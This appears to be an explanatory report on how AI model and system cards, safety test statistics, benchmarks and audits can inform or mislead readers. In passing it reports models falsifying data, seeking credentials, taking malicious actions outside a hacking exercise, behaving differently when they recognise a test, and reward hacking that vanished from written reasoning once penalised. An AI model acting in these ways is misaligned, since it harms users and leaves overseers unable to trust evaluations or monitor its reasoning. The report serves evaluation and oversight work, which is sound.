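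AB 1 gives this reply some support. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, a legislator had identified a specific gap in incident reporting and drafted a fix. However, by her office's account, much of the evidence came from what companies chose to disclose rather than from the reports that SB 53 requires. The law's update process is also narrow. From January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers, not what a good framework contains. California could learn more by requiring developers to state their thresholds in a form that others can test, even if each developer still chose its own.

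## What do model cards and system cards disclose?

Frontier developers often publish their safety information in a system card, which grew out of the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every trained model they release. At the time, serious errors often came to light only after a model had failed people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn very little about such weaknesses from the documentation, if there was any.

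### The original model card

Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections.

| Section | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model details | Identify the developer, version, date and type of model, so that readers can match known bugs to versions |
| Intended use | Explain what the model is for, who should use it and what it isn't suitable for |
| Factors | List the groups, equipment and surroundings that might affect performance |
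| Metrics | Justify the choice of performance measures and of any cut-off score |
| Evaluation data | Describe the test data and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | Describe what the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Give the results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Record the risks the developer considered and what it did about them |
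| Caveats and recommendations | List remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

The factors include conditions as well as groups of people. For example, a face detector may work less well in poor light or with a different camera, and a buyer who plans to install it in a car park needs to know that.

Results for combinations of factors matter because single-factor results can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over discrimination against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women had no chance of a job.

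The same thing can happen with a model's accuracy. Suppose the loan-scoring firm tests its system on four equally large groups:

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 40 and over | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the firm's card gave results by age and by type of work but not by both together, every figure would be 85%. Young self-employed applicants would have no way of knowing that the system is wrong about a quarter of them.

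Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. The first covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The second covers a model that flags toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for one version would mislead users of the other.

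Model cards were meant to be used alongside other documents. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how it was collected and whether the people in it consented. The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where manufacturers describe how a component performs under different test conditions. IBM's FactSheets cover a whole AI service and its life cycle. A bank might want a datasheet for its past loan data, a model card for its scoring model and a FactSheet for the complete system its loan officers use. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares these forms and notes that FactSheets take more work to write and maintain, which may be one reason model cards became the best known.

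### From two pages to 319

A few error rates cover most of what a buyer needs to know about a smile detector, because it does only one task. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and permissions around it. Developers began publishing system cards to cover this wider range of tasks and the surrounding controls. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

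A developer can also release one model as two systems. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A test of Mythos 5.1's answers to dangerous biology questions would therefore be a poor guide to the answers users can get from Fable 5.1.

System cards have become very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages. Even the reviewer, who reads such documents regularly, glossed over parts that had changed little since earlier cards. Developers also use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page uses the older term for its documents on Gemini models, so it is safer to go by a document's contents than its title.

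### Which sections developers fill in

Most models have far less documentation than this. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
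|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training details are probably common because developers already have them on file. Describing limitations takes further testing and a willingness to publish failures. Model-building tools can also write part of a card automatically, without anyone deciding to be transparent, and about 85% of the few environmental sections appeared to come directly from such tools. Cards with test results usually reported them for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

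Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. The team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. The models with new cards gained moderately more downloads, so developers have some commercial reason to write one. But each card took about 40 minutes to write, which is long enough to collect known facts about a model but not to test it properly.

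More recent studies have much smaller samples but examine the contents more closely. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements from guidelines and earlier research and checked ten cards against them. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the data, process or results, and almost all described intended uses. Only one reported on an audit, and none explained how users could interpret the model's predictions. As a group, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending ones covered 11.

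Developers aren't to blame for all of these gaps, because Mitchell and colleagues' template covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. Some requirements also fit certain models poorly. For instance, a model that converts text into numbers for a search engine doesn't interact with people, so its card hardly needs to explain how they will know they are dealing with AI.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) studied 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. It found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, information on evaluation under 52, and licences under eight. A buyer who searched the cards for "intended use" would miss many that had the information under another heading.

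Over 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance measures. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. Only about 20% addressed interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its output.

In the two larger studies, Liang and colleagues found evaluation information in 15.4% of cards, and Mamirov and colleagues found it in over 90%. Developers may have improved their cards in three years, but the studies also used different methods. Liang and colleagues looked for evaluation sections in tens of thousands of cards, many of them for obscure models, while Mamirov and colleagues counted any mention of performance measures in 100 cards. Both studies found technical details much more often than information about what can go wrong.

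### What a reader can check in one system card

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with a model it calls the most capable it has ever broadly deployed. The card shows how much a long system card can reveal, and what it can still leave readers unable to work out.

The tests did not all use the same configuration. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals) without the extra safeguards that users get. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested a version with safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version. Comparisons between cards can also mislead, because OpenAI's figures for its older models may come from later versions than the ones in those models' own cards.

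Model cards and system cards can disclose the conditions under which a model was tested. In one set of tests, OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, the default instructions on when a model must ask the user before acting.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (the earlier model) | GPT-6 Astra |
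|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The older model's rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it, which is how people normally use the models. The card reports both comparisons, whereas a brochure could quote only the more flattering one. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so 3.0% isn't an estimate of how often Astra misbehaves in an ordinary office.

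**The arithmetic.** Readers can recalculate some of the scores. On HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2 with an average answer of 3,185 characters. Because long answers tend to score better, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

This matches the adjusted score in the card. In another test, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's count is 53% lower, which supports the claim of "roughly half as many" in the opening summary.

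Readers can see which outside groups tested the model and, in some cases, how little time they had. Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Without this judgement, most readers would probably have taken the 17 in 10,000 at face value.

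OpenAI discloses unfavourable results for Astra. It states in the opening summary that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It later reports that Astra searched for credentials (passwords and keys) more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did in the coding tasks, although serious flags fell overall.

The section on data and training has a single sentence about the data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information. Readers can't tell from this whether the model was trained on a particular newspaper or medical database. On 22 September, OpenAI changed Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration" in the earlier tests. Neither the change log nor the note above the results explains the misconfiguration or gives the old scores, so a new reader can't tell whether the error was trivial.

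### Why a complete card can still be wrong

A model card can be complete and still give a false impression. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and they thought standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading results soon. They recommended other checks alongside cards, including third-party audits.

One problem is that the developer chooses most of the tests. OpenAI built a test in which Astra faced extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested for much the same tendency by giving Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs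 (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

The choice of test alone changed the result from 0% to 12%, and readers would have seen only the 0% if OpenAI had published just its own test. OpenAI warns that a zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit. The institute adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that the effect on its behaviour is unclear.

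Readers also can't repeat most of the tests. Anyone with access to Astra can run HealthBench, because it is public. But OpenAI draws many of its safety tests from users' conversations, which it has good reason to keep private, and its coding simulation relies on employees' past work. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to test on data that outsiders could also use. The drawback for a general-purpose model is that a developer could train on a public test, deliberately or not, and get a high score that means little.

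Honest developers make mistakes that outsiders would struggle to spot. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. The incorrect OpenAI health scores stayed in the card for 19 days before the correction. Anyone who compared medical chatbots in that time and never went back to the card may still be using the wrong numbers.

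Finally, a card can become outdated when the product changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, but by 11 June Anthropic had revised its description of one set of safeguards because the version first described was no longer in use. Anthropic recorded this change, but Mamirov and colleagues find that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates in its documents.

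### The case for publishing anyway

The best argument for cards is that they put a developer's claims on the public record, where other people can dispute them. Before cards, a company could call its model "robust" without giving a figure. Astra's card includes Gray Swan's results for a set of 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a bank's security team runs similar attacks and succeeds 40% of the time, it can challenge OpenAI over a specific figure. In California, a developer's false statement about catastrophic risk can also break the law.

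Published cards also let outsiders track how a developer's assessments change over time. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Readers can question that change because the earlier rating was published.

This defence works well for precise claims and poorly for vague ones, such as OpenAI's description of its training data as "diverse", which is too vague to dispute. It also assumes that someone reads the card, which is difficult when it is 319 pages long. Still, a few expert readers can serve everyone else, as financial analysts do with company accounts, and a flawed number that they can challenge is more useful than no number. The danger is that people will assume a card has been confirmed because nobody has challenged it.

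### Cards that software can read

Mamirov and colleagues propose machine-readable cards that use standard names for 20 to 30 core fields. A buyer's software could then compare hundreds of models and find empty fields. The proposal would solve the problem of the 97 labels, but the software would not detect false entries.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of rules for an AI agent in one particular job. Model and system cards describe how a system performed, whereas a Policy Card sets out what the agent may do, what it must not do and when it must ask a human. It also lists the records the agent must keep as evidence. For the retailer's refund agent, one rule could require human approval for any refund above $100, and the agent would log each approval.

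A checking program can then confirm that the card has all its required parts, that it doesn't expire before it starts, and that the retailer keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. So far this is one person's proposal, with worked examples from finance, healthcare and defence. The program tests only the form of the rules, so it would pass a card whose refund limit customers could avoid by splitting a claim.

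## How far do reported test results show how a system will behave?

The figures in a system card describe how a model did on a limited set of tests, but people who rely on the model want to know how it will handle untested requests. Predicting that from the test results takes some arithmetic and several assumptions, and a reader can check both.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the retailer sends its refund agent 1,000 requests for more than the $100 limit, and the agent refuses them all. It's tempting to conclude that the failure rate is zero, but a system that fails occasionally could also get a clean result by luck. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

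(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Unless n is small, this is very close to 3/n. For 1,000 tests it is 0.3%, so a system that passed every test could still fail on about 3,000 of a million over-limit requests.

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. The bound means only that if the rate were above 0.3%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
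|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 0.001 |

Srivastava gives the figures for 29, 299 and 2,995 tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also gives 2,995, for software that reads financial documents, but warns against treating it as a universal sample size. The number of tests needed depends on the error rate the software's owner can tolerate.

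Many public safety tests are too small to support strong claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts would still have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Even a perfect score on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, can't show that a model's rate of harmful answers is below 0.14%.

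Testing alone will never establish the very low failure rates that people expect of aircraft. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which gives the three-billion figure, suggests combining tests with mathematical proof. If engineers can prove that a program works correctly on 99.9% of its expected inputs, they only need to sample from the remaining 0.1%, which reduces the number of test runs from three billion to three million. Nobody can do this for a large language model as a whole, but the retailer could do it for the few lines of ordinary code that block payments above $100.

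### When the bound doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 requests were 50 requests, each reworded 20 times. If the agent treats all rewordings of the same request alike, the retailer has only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

The bound also covers only the kind of request that was in the test. If one live request in 50 is over the limit, a million live requests include 20,000 over-limit ones, and 0.3% of those is 60 failures. Applying the 0.3% to all requests would greatly overestimate the number of overpayments. The bound also doesn't cover other errors, such as refusing a refund that the customer is owed.

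Attackers keep trying until something works and then repeat it or share it, so their requests aren't random. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After that, the system could fail nearly every time someone copies the successful attempt.

Test results also don't put any bound on how a system will behave with unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, the retailer might test the agent only on typed English messages and later let customers upload photographs of receipts.

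Adding a second safeguard may help little unless someone has shown that the two fail independently. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 0.3% of over-limit requests and the check on the payment server misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.003% of cases, or 30 in a million. But both might read the order total from the same corrupted field and fail on the same orders. Srivastava therefore uses the smaller of the two rates as the upper limit when independence is unproven. Here that is 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million, the same as for the agent alone.

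### Does the test measure what the claim is about?

A system can pass 10,000 tests that don't measure the behavior its developer claims. Suppose a retailer tests whether its AI agent follows a spending limit, using only polite requests written by its own staff, and then advertises that the agent "resists manipulation". The tests measured whether the agent follows the limit when nobody is trying to fool it.

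Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading research conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example, since two benchmarks meant to measure it can count different answers as harmful.

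In a review of research published up to 2024, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also did not cover the private safety tests in today's system cards. Even so, its findings are a good reason to look at a benchmark's questions before assuming it measures what its name suggests.

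The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. Many developers test mathematical ability with problems from AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that the problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model calculates with large numbers. A bank would need other tests to check a model's loan calculations.

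A test's answer key is sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. The 99 questions were not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole exam could be quite different.

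### Scores that are too high or too low

A model's training data may have included the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real coding problems that developers used for years to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended dropping the benchmark, which OpenAI itself had published. By then the top score had reached 80.9%.

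OpenAI had reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions:

27.6% × 59.4% = 16.4%

On at least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the tests could reject a correct answer. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so it is unclear what an 80% score means. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

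It's hard to measure how much contamination inflates a score. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems it judged contaminated and recalculated the ten best results. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which would take a score of 80% down to about 71%, and by up to 55.9% on a similar benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. They fell most on hard problems, where remembering the answer helps most. Another approach is to compare scores on older and newer benchmarks. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* cautions that SWE-bench Pro is also harder by design, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

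Replacing an old benchmark may not solve the problem for long. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a task about musical harmony. It listed four vocal ranges that appear only in the task's hidden test. Some base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) also reproduced whole benchmark questions with their reference answers.

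Other scores are too low because the testers didn't try hard enough. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, more attempts, extra tools or further training. Weak elicitation is most misleading when a low score is reassuring. If a developer gives a model ten minutes and no tools for a hacking exercise, the model's failure doesn't show that a criminal using the same model with a month and a full set of tools would fail too. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities. Every developer that reports that a model can't do something dangerous should also say how confident it is in its elicitation.

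Thorough testing is also expensive. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running benchmarks on the most capable models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. One set of nine benchmarks cost $40,000 to run once on nine models. At those prices, testers will be tempted to run each question only once.

### Right once or right every time

A single run may not show how unreliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

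| How the researchers counted success | Best five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Correct at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Correct consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The 100% shows that these models can answer every family of questions, though they don't do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the second and third measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

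To see what this means for a headline figure, take two invented systems that each read invoices with 97% accuracy. System A always misreads the same 3% of invoices, which are handwritten, and is right about the rest. System B has a 3% chance of misreading any invoice on any try. If success means four correct readings in a row, A still scores 97%, but B scores:

0.97^4 = 88.5%

A company could use A safely by sending handwritten invoices to a clerk. With B, it can't tell which invoices to send, though having B read each one several times and comparing the answers would catch many of the mistakes. Both systems score 97%, so a buyer also needs the consistency figure. This matters even more for agents that carry out long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 97% chance of going right, the agent completes the whole task without an error only 54% of the time.

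Kelly and colleagues' figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Every question they kept was built from one that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions would be. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A bank that uses a model only on text might see better results, but it would have to test that itself.

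### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models can tell the two apart, explains how recognising a test could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

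How often either happens is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the recent research:

- Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models can often tell when they are in a test, and Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that larger models are better at it.
- Hua and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. This shows that such a model is possible, not that any developer has released one.
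- Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models that mention being in a test behave much as they otherwise would.
- Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have one without the other.

These studies suggest that models often recognise tests but don't always behave differently as a result, so it would be wrong to discard every result from a model that noticed the test. But a tester who can't rule out a change in behaviour has weaker evidence, and some testers have concluded that they have too little. Apollo's reservations about its tests of GPT-6 Astra are one example, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

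Developers can only partly measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. The simplest method is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this misses any recognition that it doesn't write down. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probe for each of the six models, given one test prompt and one real-use prompt, would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference could come from the prompts' style rather than from the models recognizing a test.

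A more direct check is to alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues did this with their specially trained model and got it to behave in a test as it did with users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which many outside testers don't have. Developers also measure test awareness in different ways, so a model whose system card reports a rate of 30% may not notice tests more often than one whose card reports 10%.

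### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

Written reasoning is useful evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to leave things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task as intended, for example by editing a failing software test so that it passes.

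Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training (main passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Meanwhile, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

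Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased in line with the signs:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model would have mentioned fewer hacks while committing more of them, and the number it left out would have quadrupled.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the same effect could happen in any developer's training. If a system card reports that a monitor found little misbehaviour in a model's reasoning, readers also need to know whether the developer ever penalised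 the content of that reasoning.

### Evidence from real use

Monitoring after release avoids some of these problems because real users send the requests, and they send far more than any developer could write. The main difficulty is noticing failures. In a test, the examiner knows the right answer to every question, while in live use an error may go unseen.

If staff find no failures in n live requests, and their checks catch a share d of the failures that occur, the 95% upper bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d). Suppose the refund agent receives 40,000 over-limit requests in six months. The retailer's bookkeepers find no overpayments, but their checks catch only one overpayment in three:

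3 / (40,000 × 1/3) = 0.0225%

This is still about 13 times tighter than the 0.3% from the retailer's 1,000 tests. The retailer does need to know how good its checks are, which it could find out by planting known errors or having someone examine a random sample of orders in full. If it changed the model halfway through, the six months of data come from two different systems.

Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. A customer who gets $50 too little will probably complain, but one who gets $500 too much may not. The retailer could receive hundreds of complaints about refunds that were too small and none about refunds that were too large, even if the agent makes both mistakes equally often.

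Incident reports are better at showing that a failure is possible than at showing how common it is. One report of an agent leaking a customer's address disproves the claim that it never does so. But suppose product A has 12 reported incidents in 100 million uses and product B has three in one million. A has four times as many incidents, but B's rate is 25 times A's. Even the rates are only comparable if both companies look equally hard for incidents, since a company with good monitoring will find more to report.

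Evidence from real use also comes only after release. That may be acceptable for errors in refunds, which the retailer can correct, but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, where the first incident could be a catastrophe. Assessments of harms like that have to rely mostly on tests before release, despite the tests' faults.

### What a reader needs to know about a result

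A developer's claim that its model is "99.8% safe" could mean one failure in 500 tests or 20 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.9% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second. The claim also leaves out other details, which can matter more than the number of tests.

| Detail | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and safeguards | The product on sale may be set up differently |
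| Number of tests and number of failures | The percentage alone gives no upper bound |
| Where the test questions came from | Reworded copies add little, and public questions may be in the training data |
| Number of tries and the rule for success | "Right once in four tries" and "right every time" are very different claims |
| How the tester scored the answers | The answer key or the automatic grader may be wrong |
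| Tools, time and effort given to the model | A low score may reflect a weak attempt |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Its behaviour with real users may differ |
| Date of the test and changes since then | The result may no longer apply |

Some of these details take little effort to report. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that a developer already has the data to report an upper bound, since it knows how many tests it ran and how many the model failed. Checking for contamination or test recognition takes considerable work, and the methods are still imperfect. A developer that hasn't done those checks can at least say so in one sentence.

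## What does an independent audit add?

An auditor with inside access can sometimes tell whether a developer misread its own data, which readers of a system card usually can't do even if they recalculate its figures. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the argument with access to non-public material. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about its own use of the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

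METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Readers of both documents therefore learned that the conclusion was probably right but that the published argument for it was weak.

### "Nothing has come to our attention"

Few audits give their reasons in this much detail. Accountants instead use standard wording to tell readers how much checking supports a conclusion. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's emissions or its compliance with a policy. It allows either reasonable assurance or limited assurance, which rests on less evidence.

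Suppose the retailer claims that from March to May its refund agent never paid more than $100 on one order without human approval. For limited assurance, an auditor might question the staff, read the procedures and look for odd patterns in the monthly totals. For reasonable assurance, she would also test the approval system and trace a sample of payments back to their approvals. The sample has to be large enough that a few unapproved refunds would probably show up.

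| Conclusion | Typical wording | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with reasonable assurance | "In our opinion", the retailer complied in all material respects | Extensive work found no material problem |
| Clean, with limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that it did not comply | Less work found no material problem |
| Qualified | "Except for" a stated problem, the retailer complied | The problem is material but confined |
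| Adverse | The retailer did not comply | The problem is material and widespread |
| Disclaimer | The auditor expresses no conclusion | She couldn't get enough evidence |

If approvals failed on one weekend in April, the auditor would probably qualify her conclusion. If the approval system never worked, her conclusion would be adverse. If the retailer had deleted its logs, she might have to disclaim a conclusion.

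The value of an auditor's statement that "nothing has come to our attention" depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked for problems. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the auditor's work and to warn that it was less extensive than for reasonable assurance. Readers should read that summary before the conclusion. The standard doesn't require companies to publish the report, so the public probably sees more clean conclusions than adverse ones.

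### One day or six months

Audits also differ in the time they cover. American software suppliers often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the US accountants' institute. The report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

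Suppose the loan-scoring firm has a rule that anyone who leaves loses access to customers' data within 24 hours. For a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the auditor confirms that the firm has a process that could achieve this. For a Type 2 report covering March to August, she picks 25 people who left and compares the date each person left with the date their access ended. If two of them kept their access for nine days, she lists both as exceptions.

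The auditor might still give a clean opinion, for instance because the firm's other controls stopped the two from reaching any data. A bank should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion. It can usually get them by signing a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 2 badge on a website doesn't show any exceptions the auditor found, and often doesn't show whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2.

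A report covering the period to August also provides no evidence about November. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but their own management writes it, so it is a first-party claim. Neither type of SOC 2 report shows that a model's answers are fair or safe.

### Could the company fool the auditor?

Limited and reasonable assurance were designed for companies whose records auditors know how to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The levels depend partly on whether an auditor could detect deliberate deception.

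| Level | Duration and access | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A fixed period, with much of the information coming from the company | Examine a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
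| AAL-3 | Access across the relevant systems and processes | Take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Use checks that hold up even if the company is trying to deceive | Not yet feasible |

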